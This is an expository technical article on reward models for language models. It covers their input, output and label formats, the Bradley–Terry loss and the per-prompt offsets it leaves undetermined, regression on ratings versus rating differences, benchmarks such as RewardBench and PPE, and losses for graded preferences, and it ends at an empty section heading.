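# Reward model output formats: single scores, comparisons, written grades and distributions over quality levels

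## What a reward model takes in, puts out and learns from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models use its judgments to train those models further or to choose among their outputs. Most reward models are themselves language models adapted to judging, but their output formats differ. Some give a single number. Others pick the better of two responses or write a critique that ends in a grade, and a newer kind gives a probability for each of several ordered quality levels. The format affects which labels a developer has to collect and how the judgments can be used.

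### What developers use the judgments for

Reward models became common through their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the process that *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes, people first see a prompt with two or more responses and say which they prefer. Engineers then train a copy of the language model to predict these preferences, and this copy becomes the reward model. The original model, known as the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimization (PPO), with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

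Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the set more likely to include a good response, but also more likely to include a bad one that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) varied N from 1 to 32 and found this kind of over-optimization with many reward models on a coding test.

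Reward models also filter training data. A developer uses one to score a large pool of machine-written solutions and keeps the good ones for training, for example by discarding everything below a quality threshold. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the three main applications of reward models.

These uses make different demands on a score. Best-of-N needs only the right order among responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for that prompt would change nothing. A fixed threshold also needs scores to be comparable across prompts, so that a 7 for a poem means roughly the same as a 7 for a proof. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes it a central criticism of scores learned from comparisons that they offer no trustworthy acceptance threshold. RLHF's demands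 fall between these two. The algorithm uses the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so two reward models that rank responses identically can still train a policy differently. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt affects RLHF, in addition to the model's accuracy.

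### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as the digit 7. To predict the next token, it computes a real number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over all the tokens. If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two tokens the formula shrinks to the logistic function of the difference between the logits, σ(z₁ − z₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). A lead of 1 then gives a probability of about 73%.

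To build a reward model from a language model, an engineer can keep the layer that produces the logits and look at the probabilities of a few relevant tokens, such as "A" and "B" or the digits 1 to 9. The engineer can also replace that layer with one that produces a single number, which is how scalar reward models are usually built.

### Input, output and label

Researchers sort reward models into "pointwise" and "pairwise" ones, but the terms cause confusion because authors apply them to different things. Liu and colleagues define them by output, so a pointwise model gives each response its own score and a pairwise model returns the preferred candidate. The comparison table in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* sorts models by whether the input is a single response or a pair. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), another survey, applies the terms to the annotations in benchmarks.

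An ordinary scalar reward model has pointwise input and output but pairwise labels, so neither word alone describes it. It takes in one response and puts out one number. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. During training, the model scores the two responses separately, and the training objective pushes the chosen score above the rejected one using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a preference is the logistic function of the score difference. After training, the model can score a response with nothing to compare it to.

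GRAM (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) learns from the same kind of label, but it takes an instruction, the prompt and both responses as input and predicts the token "A" or "B". To score a single response, Wang and colleagues first have the language model write a reference response. They then give GRAM the two responses in both orders, since such judges tend to favour one position, and average the probabilities that the response being scored wins. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, measures quality relative to the reference and requires generating an extra response and running GRAM twice.

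A generative grader writes its grade as text, often after a critique. The CLoud reward model also writes a critique, but then takes its score from a separate numerical output layer. The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) of 2026 produces a level distribution, which gives a probability for each quality level from 1 to 9. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* nevertheless lists OPRM's output as a "continuous score", because the last step averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, into an expected score. A user can always average a level distribution into a score this way, but cannot recover the distribution from the score.

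Annotators can do more than pick the better of two responses. Lambert and colleagues mention some interfaces that allow ties and others that have a scale for how strong the preference is. An answer such as "much better" is a graded comparison. Annotators can also judge a single response, either with a quality level (good, normal, bad) or with a numeric rating. Marking a response correct or incorrect uses a quality scale with two levels. Developers often convert richer labels into preference pairs. Part of RewardBench's chat data, for instance, pairs responses rated 10 with responses rated 1. The original ratings can't be recovered from the pair alone, because ratings of 3 and 2 would produce the same preference as ratings of 10 and 1.

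Developers have built reward models with many combinations of the three choices, among them these:

| Input | Output | Training labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Number | Preference pairs | Skywork-Reward |
| One response | Number | Graded comparisons | HelpSteer2-Preference |
| One response | Number, combined from several attributes | Numeric ratings | ArmoRM |
| One response | Critique and number | Preference pairs | CLoud |
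| One response | Critique and written grade | Mixed preference and rating data | DeepSeek-GRM |
| One response | Level distribution | Preference pairs | OPRM |
| One response | Level distribution | Preference pairs with quality levels | OPRM with region flooding tuning |
| Two responses | Number | Preference pairs | PairRM |
| Two responses | Choice of "A" or "B" | Preference pairs | GRAM |
| Two responses | Written verdict | None; the developer only writes instructions | GPT-4o as a judge |

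In most of the literature, "PRM" stands for process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning rather than the finished response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead uses it for "probabilistic reward model", which treats the quality of a whole response as a random variable. The two ideas are unrelated, so it is safer to write both names out.

### Ordinal and interval scales

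Quality levels such as "bad", "normal" and "good" are ordered, but the labels do not specify how far apart they are, a problem that plain preference pairs do not raise. A scale on which only the order carries information is ordinal. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, even though the zero point is arbitrary.

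Suppose a reward model gives response A a 100% chance of being normal and response B an even chance of being good or bad. If bad, normal and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both responses average 2. If the codes are 1, 2 and 10, B has the higher average, 5.5 to 2. If they are 1, 9 and 10, A has the higher average, 9 to 5.5. All three codings keep the levels in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine which response is better. Anyone who averages the levels is also assuming how far apart they are, even if unintentionally.

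*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes OPRM's rewards as lying on an ordinal scale, but it computes the expected score as a weighted average of the digits 1 to 9, which adds the assumption that the steps between digits are equal. This may work well in practice, but labels such as "good" and "bad" cannot confirm that the steps are equal. Training on numeric ratings with a squared-error objective makes a similar assumption, because predicting 3 when the true rating is 2 gets the same penalty as predicting 5 when the true rating is 4. Bradley–Terry scores are easier to justify as interval measurements because, if the model holds, a gap of 1 means the same odds of preference anywhere on the scale.

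### The benchmarks and their present standing

A handful of public test sets supply most of the evidence on how well reward models work.

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model is right when it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

**PPE Preference**, half of the Preference Proxy Evaluations by Frick and colleagues, has 16,038 response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The task is to predict the vote, and the accuracy figure excludes ties.

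**PPE Correctness**, the other half, has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses sampled from the same language model. The reward model has to pick correct responses over incorrect ones, both in pairs and when selecting the best of up to 32.

RMB (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios. It tests a reward model on comparing pairs of responses and on picking the best response from a larger set.

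RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives each of its roughly 1,330 prompts a correct response and a subtly wrong one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The benchmark tests a reward model on all nine pairings of a correct response with a wrong one. In the hard pairings, the wrong response is more elaborate than the correct one.

RewardBench has become the least reliable of these benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a second overall average that excludes it because of "known data contamination issues", meaning that test material has leaked into training data. A high RewardBench score can also mislead. In the same paper's results, the open model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B beats OpenAI's GPT-4o on RewardBench by 93.8% to 86.7%, but loses to it on PPE Preference by 56.6% to 67.1%. Frick and colleagues found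 that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

RewardBench's questions may still be sound. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on its successor, RewardBench 2. The correlation was weaker among reward models from other groups, which they read as a possible sign of "metric capture". Developers have most likely tuned their models and data towards the old test, so a high public score on it is now probably weak evidence of anything other than that tuning.

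RewardBench 2, released in June 2025 by largely the same team, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In all but one domain, the reward model has to find the one right response among four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Scores were about 20 points lower than on the first version. The remaining domain, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gap between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. This test suits numerical outputs but is awkward for a judge that can only name a winner. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), whose judges pick the best of four, dropped the 102 Ties items because they didn't fit its set-up.

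Researchers still use the older tests alongside the successor. *Beyond Rubrics* reported results on both versions of RewardBench in June 2026, *AdaJudge* (2026) used RM-Bench, and the OPRM results come from the first RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RMB.

Each of the other benchmarks has its own weakness. PPE Correctness takes its prompts from public tests such as MATH and GPQA, and Malik and colleagues also warn of contamination there, since developers use the same tests to guide the development of their language models. PPE Preference is easy to refresh with new votes, but its scores are hard to interpret. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on older sets of human preferences, and a similar limit probably applies to Arena votes. In RMB, a language model decided which responses count as better, so a high score partly measures agreement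 with that model's judgment. RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as RewardBench, though its responses are new.

Accuracy on such tests also predicts performance in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models through best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected responses. For PPO, the benchmark was mostly useful for identifying poor reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and even a top-scoring reward model often failed to help when it and the policy were trained from different starting models. This happened, for example, when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same Llama base model.

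None of these benchmarks tests filtering by a threshold. They all compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt would not change its results. Even the PPE Correctness measure that uses scores to classify answers as right or wrong first rescales them within each prompt, which removes any such constant. Evidence about absolute quality has to come from other tests, and for OPRM these are mainly smaller ones that its developers designed.

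## Single scores learned from comparisons or from ratings

Most scalar reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change their training loss. Training on numeric ratings instead fixes the level of the scores for each prompt, but the model also learns any quirks in how raters treat different prompts.

### The output layer and the Bradley–Terry loss

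The output layer of a scalar reward model, which takes the place of the layer that produces logits, is very small. At the end of the response, the rest of the network has computed a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and the output layer turns it into the score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network along with the new layer.

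A preference pair contains no target value for r, so training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, it is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

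Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46.

The gradient determines how strongly each pair moves the scores. If p is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, then

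∂L/∂r_c = −(1 − p) and ∂L/∂r_r = 1 − p

A training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong ranking. That probability is 0.23 in the example, but only 0.01 for a pair the model already ranks correctly with 99% confidence.

The gradient for the weights w is −(1 − p)(h_c − h_r), where h_c and h_r are the vectors for the two responses. Anything the vectors share cancels, and the constant b gets no gradient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

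For a single pair, the loss has no minimum. A gap of 5 between the two scores gives a loss of 0.007 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005, so a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap. Disagreement between annotators limits the gap. If one annotator in four prefers the other response, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. But most responses appear in only one comparison, so in practice the limit has to come from similar pairs with opposite labels or from stopping training early.

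### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 102.0 and 100.8. The gap is still 1.2, so the probability, the loss and the gradient all stay the same. The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

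The loss depends only on such differences, so r and r′ fit any set of same-prompt preference pairs equally well, and the labels do not identify c(x). *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on selecting responses across prompts, shows that the share of score variance that lies between prompts can be anything from 0 to almost 1, depending on c, with no effect on the loss, the pairwise accuracy or the ranking within any prompt.

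The following two reward models have exactly the same Bradley–Terry loss, since the second differs only by a constant of −5 on the proof prompt:

| Prompt | Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Write a poem | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prove a theorem | C | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Prove a theorem | D | 0.1 | −4.9 |

A developer who keeps every response scoring above 1.0 would keep A and C under the first model but only A under the second. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring half of the pool would keep A and C under the first model and A and B under the second. Preference pairs cannot determine which selection is right, so they do not justify setting an acceptance threshold or comparing responses to different prompts.

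In a real reward model, c(x) won't be completely arbitrary. The same network scores responses to every prompt, and its starting weights and the features it uses to separate good from bad responses will produce some offset for each prompt. These offsets may partly track quality, but training on the loss doesn't make them do so. A developer therefore has to check the scores against another kind of label before relying on a threshold.

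Best-of-N works without the missing information, and in theory so does RLHF. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result by Rafailov and colleagues that a reward term depending only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy when training penalizes drift from the starting model.

Comparisons determine the size of the gaps between scores, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds. Doubling every score would change the predicted 77% in the example to 92%, and a developer could check that prediction by asking more annotators.

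Preference data can contradict the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, so 88% of annotators should prefer A to C. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every such cycle. They can't if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because all three log-odds would be positive. Training still produces scores in that case, but some of the probabilities they imply will be wrong.

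Meeting the condition doesn't show that the scores measure quality, either. If annotators consistently favor familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley–Terry scores can represent this bias perfectly, and it becomes part of the reward.

### What the Bradley–Terry assumption buys

Statisticians normally use the Bradley–Terry model for a modest number of players who meet many times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A reward modelling dataset typically has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears in one comparison on average. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward model also has to score new responses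 that have not been compared with anything.

The score is a function of the vector h, so what the network learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for vectors that stay fixed while a small neural network learns to turn them into scores. If the true reward varies smoothly with the vector and preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, the estimated reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is weaker for responses that are far apart in quality, because their preference probabilities are near 0 or 1, where a small error in the probability corresponds to a large error in the score. They conclude that the compared responses should be relatively close in reward. The theorem doesn't cover the common practice of training the whole language model.

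Sun and colleagues also explain what the logistic function assumes about annotators. Each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution across annotators. A probability of 0.77 then means that 77% of annotators would choose the first response. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, and Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic curve to empirical fit and mathematical convenience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead derives the logistic curve as a special case of a model in which quality itself has a distribution.

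Sun and colleagues argue that for many purposes a developer doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. Picking the best response requires only the right order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward would do. They instead split up each pair, label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and that one response. The classifier's logit serves as the score, which reflects how likely a response is to be preferred to a typical alternative. The developer can use almost any classification method, including decision trees.

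One study compared Bradley–Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models and prompts from two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for human annotators, which made it possible to vary the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the same stand-in annotators scored its choice. The classifiers generally picked better responses, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

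These results support using the classifier for best-of-N with noisy labels. They are weaker evidence for using it in RLHF, which also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. The classifier also doesn't recover absolute quality. Each same-prompt pair contributes one winner and one loser, so half of the labels for any prompt are 1 whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

Comparing responses to different prompts could determine the missing offsets c(x). The predicted preference between a response to x and a response to x′ depends on c(x) − c(x′), so enough of these comparisons would leave only one arbitrary constant for the whole scale. Sun and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons gave better best-of-500 selection than same-prompt comparisons. The gains were largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality.

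It is unclear how well people could compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof. The simulated annotator avoided this difficulty by comparing two scores. But if it had learned from same-prompt pairs, its preferences across prompts would depend on the same arbitrary per-prompt offsets.

### Scoring two responses together

Jiang, Ren and Lin (*LLM-Blender*, 2023) argue that scoring responses separately makes them harder to rank when they all come from capable language models and differ only subtly. Their ranker, PairRanker, takes the prompt and both candidates as one text, so the network can relate any word in one candidate to any word in the other.

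A special marker precedes the prompt and each of the two candidates, i and j, and the network computes a vector at each marker. A small output network scores candidate i from its vector and the prompt's, then scores candidate j the same way. Candidate i's score minus candidate j's, written s_ij, measures the confidence that i is better. Swapping the candidates can change the result, so Jiang and colleagues shuffle their order during training and compute both orders when ranking.

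The original PairRanker learned from automatic measures of how closely a candidate resembled a reference answer. Its successor, PairRM, learned from six datasets of human preferences, according to its documentation page, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*. PairRM is small by current standards, with 0.4 billion parameters. On one set of human comparisons, its developers report 59.1% agreement, compared with 59.9% for UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and 61.9% for GPT-4. That is a strong result for PairRM's size, but it differs from UltraRM in too many ways to attribute the result to the joint input alone.

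PairRM takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and produces a number for each response. The number for A depends on the prompt and both responses, so replacing B can change it. PairRM therefore can't score a response on its own. A developer could supply a reference response to compare it with, as GRAM's developers do, but the result would then depend on the reference.

To rank N responses, Jiang and colleagues compare every pair in both orders. They score each response by adding up the confidence in its favour and subtracting the confidence against it, so adding or removing a competitor changes the score. They also describe a shorter procedure that compares the current winner with the next candidate until none are left.

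One theoretical advantage of joint input over separate scores is that the model can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because s_AB and s_BC need not add up to s_AC. The developer then has to choose a rule for picking a winner, and if that rule doesn't compare every pair, the winner may depend on the order in which the candidates are compared.

Researchers still build models this way. *PEAR*, a 2026 metric for machine translation, takes a source sentence and two translations and returns a positive number if the first translation is better and a negative one if the second is.

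### Regression on ratings and on rating differences

Some datasets have a numeric rating for each response, such as a helpfulness grade from 0 to 4. A developer can train a scalar reward model to predict the rating s directly, by minimising the squared error:

L = (r(x, y) − s)²

With this objective, adding a constant to the scores does change the loss. If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, scores of 4 and 2 give zero loss, while scores of 104 and 102 give a loss of 10,000 each. In *Poolwise*'s terms, regression pulls each prompt's offset towards that prompt's average rating. A threshold of 3 is then meaningful, as long as raters used the scale the same way for every prompt.

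They may not have done so. Raters could be stricter about proofs than about poems, for example. A developer who distrusts the levels can train on the differences between ratings for the same prompt instead:

L = ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (s₁ − s₂))²

Training a reward model to match the difference between two responses' ratings preserves the size of the gap, which plain preference pairs don't record. As with preference pairs, the absolute level of the scores is lost. If the ratings differ by 2, scores of 4 and 2, 3 and 1, or 104 and 102 all give zero loss.

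A reward model trained on the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt doesn't learn the absolute level of the ratings, but it can rank responses better than one trained on the ratings themselves. For example, suppose a very simple reward model can use only the length of a response. For one prompt, a response of length 1 has a rating of 2 and a response of length 2 has a rating of 1. Another prompt draws longer responses and more generous ratings, so that length 3 gets a 5 and length 4 gets a 4. Within each prompt, an extra unit of length lowers the rating by one point. But the straight line that best fits all four ratings rises by one point per unit of length, so regression on ratings would pick the longer and worse response for both prompts. Regression on differences finds the correct slope of −1.

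Lee and colleagues analyse this trade-off in general. They assume that the true average rating is a sum of two parts:

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x)

The reward model can learn the first part, f*. The second, b*, is a disturbance that depends only on the prompt and can take any form. In the length example, f* is minus the length, and b* is 3 for the first prompt and 8 for the second. Lee and colleagues measure a reward model's error after subtracting its average score for each prompt, so only differences between responses to the same prompt count. Under further conditions on the data, a small error of this kind implies a small regret, which is the reward a user loses by taking the response the reward model scores highest instead of the best one.

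Their first result is for a developer who chooses from a finite set of M candidate functions. The data consists of N_x prompts with the same number of rated responses each, or N ratings in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constant factors, the mean squared error is at most

- **Ratings:** 2ε + ((F² + F·R) / N_x + σ² / N) · log(M/δ)
- **Differences:** (F² / N_x + (σ² + F·R) / N) · log(M/δ)

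F is the largest absolute value that any candidate function takes, R bounds the size of the ratings, and σ² bounds the variance of the rating noise. The misspecification error ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate at predicting the full average rating, which includes b*. In the length example, the best line misses the ratings by 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so ε is 1.25.

The bound for regression on ratings includes ε, which doesn't shrink with more data. Regression on differences removes ε from the bound, because b* cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. It also divides the F·R term by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, which makes the term 64 times smaller when there are 64 responses per prompt.

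Upper bounds on error alone can't show that one method beats the other, since the actual errors could lie well below the bounds. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case where regression on ratings provably fails, while regression on differences picks the best response with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as the number of prompts grows.

For linear models, which compute the score as a weighted sum of known features, neither method is always better. Regression on differences still removes ε, but it uses only the variation between responses to the same prompt. Suppose politeness affects quality, and responses to some prompts are nearly all polite while responses to others are nearly all rude. Few pairs then contrast a polite response with a rude one. Regression on ratings can also use the contrast between prompts, which helps if the levels are trustworthy and hurts otherwise.

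A simulation shows both effects. Lee and colleagues generated 200 prompts with eight responses each, where the feature that mattered took its less common value in only 2% of responses. Without disturbance, regression on ratings had a regret 0.004 lower than regression on differences. With a moderate disturbance, regression on differences had the lower regret by 0.019, and with the largest disturbance by 0.25. When the less common value never occurred, regression on ratings had the lower regret at every disturbance they tried, by at least 0.57. They also mixed the two losses, choosing the mixture by how well it predicted rating differences on held-out prompts. The mixture performed nearly as well as the better method wherever the less common value occurred at all.

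In their language-model experiment, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, with 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and ratings from three existing reward models. They trained linear models on fixed vectors from the language model, using 800 of the prompts and between 2 and 512 rated responses per prompt. They then used these models to select from all 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, regression on differences had significantly lower regret for all three sources of ratings. At 512, its regret was 9.7% lower with ratings from a Llama-based Skywork model, 13.0% lower with a Qwen-based one and 24.0% lower with ArmoRM.

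The advantage of using score differences looks real in this set-up, but the reason is uncertain. The Skywork models learned from preference pairs, so the offsets in their scores are largely arbitrary, and differences should help them most. But the biggest gain came with ArmoRM, which learned from ratings. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism.

The conditions are also unusual. Human annotators rarely rate 64 responses to one prompt, and a reward model whose whole network is trained could learn much of b* from the prompt, which would reduce ε. A second experiment, on 100 competition mathematics problems, compared regression on ratings with training on preferences derived from those ratings. Training on preferences led to 16 correct answers and regression to 15 with one type of model, and 13 and 10 with another. These differences are too small to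 be strong evidence for either method.

The analysis also treats b* as a nuisance, which is right for choosing among responses to one prompt. For filtering, though, b* may be what the developer needs. If every response to a hard proof problem is wrong, their low average rating is a good reason to discard them all, and regression on differences loses that information.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

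Most comparisons between rating-based and preference-based reward models use different datasets for the two. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this by collecting both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses. They first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose the better one and stated how strongly they preferred it. They could reject both as invalid but could not declare a tie.

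Three to five annotators labelled most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They discarded pairs where even these three were far apart or their average was roughly zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, so preferences contain some information that the ratings do not.

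Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. "Weighted" in the table refers to a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives stronger preferences more influence.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
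| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry, then extrapolation | 94.1 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

Reward models trained on ratings did better than those trained on plain preferences, but the difference nearly disappeared once the loss took preference strength into account. Wang and colleagues conclude that label format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

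Combining the two formats gave the best results, but only in one order and with the weighted loss. The 94.1 result used extrapolation, which moves the network's weights further in the direction they had already moved between the regression model and the combined model.

The run with converted ratings controls for the extra round of training. It had the same two stages, but its preference pairs came from the ratings instead of from the annotators' direct comparisons, and it did not improve on regression alone. The gain therefore seems to come from new information in the preferences, not from the extra round of training. A separate test supports this. Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the policy trained on real preferences scored 52.8 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 47.7.

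The differences on RewardBench are small, however, and sampling error alone is about half a point for a test of its size at an accuracy near 93%. Wang and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. The figures are good evidence that the formats perform similarly, but weaker evidence for any particular ranking.

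RewardBench also can't measure how training changed the scale of the scores. The regression model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where each number has a meaning in the rating guidelines, and Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of model for filtering by a threshold. The model that scored 94.1 started from the regression model's weights, but after the Bradley–Terry stage and the extrapolation, its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. A response with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

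## Comparisons that also say how much better

A developer can still train an ordinary scalar reward model on graded comparisons, such as HelpSteer2's "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The loss differs because it has to relate each ordered label to the gap between two scores.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to ignore the strength of the preference and reduce each label to chosen and rejected. Llama 3's developers collected four levels of strength, but they merged the top two and discarded all pairs from the other two, as Liu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024).

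### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers who use preference strength have mostly adjusted the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. The unadjusted loss is −log σ(s), where s is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ(s − m)

Its developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure", and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.31, so training pushes the scores much further apart. This method assumes that the developer knows roughly the minimum gap in reward model scores that each label should produce. The loss does not penalize a gap that is too large, even for a pair that annotators found almost equal.

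For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by a weight m of 1, 2 or 3:

L = −m · log σ(s)

They compare this weighting to showing the model pairs with stronger preferences more often. The weighting assumes that one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. Suppose that, for very similar pairs, one annotator finds A much better than B and another finds B slightly better than A. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. If the labels never conflict, the weights set no target for the gap and only change how much each pair influences training.

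A soft label replaces the certain winner with a probability p:

L = −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from a report on Apple's language models, in which p is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65, depending on the strength of the preference. The loss is lowest when the score gap s equals log(p / (1 − p)), so the target gaps for the four labels are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, and training narrows any gap that is wider than its target. This assumes that each label corresponds to a known share of people who would prefer the chosen response.

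The evidence that these changes help is mixed. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear difference in quality, and that larger margins improved it further. But Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the improvements diminished with scale. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, adding a margin raised the RewardBench safety score by 4.1 points and lowered the reasoning score by 3.1, leaving the overall score unchanged. The weighted loss raised the overall score by 1.2 points. When they trained policies directly on the preferences, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on Arena Hard, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points each.

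### An ordered-logit model of the annotator

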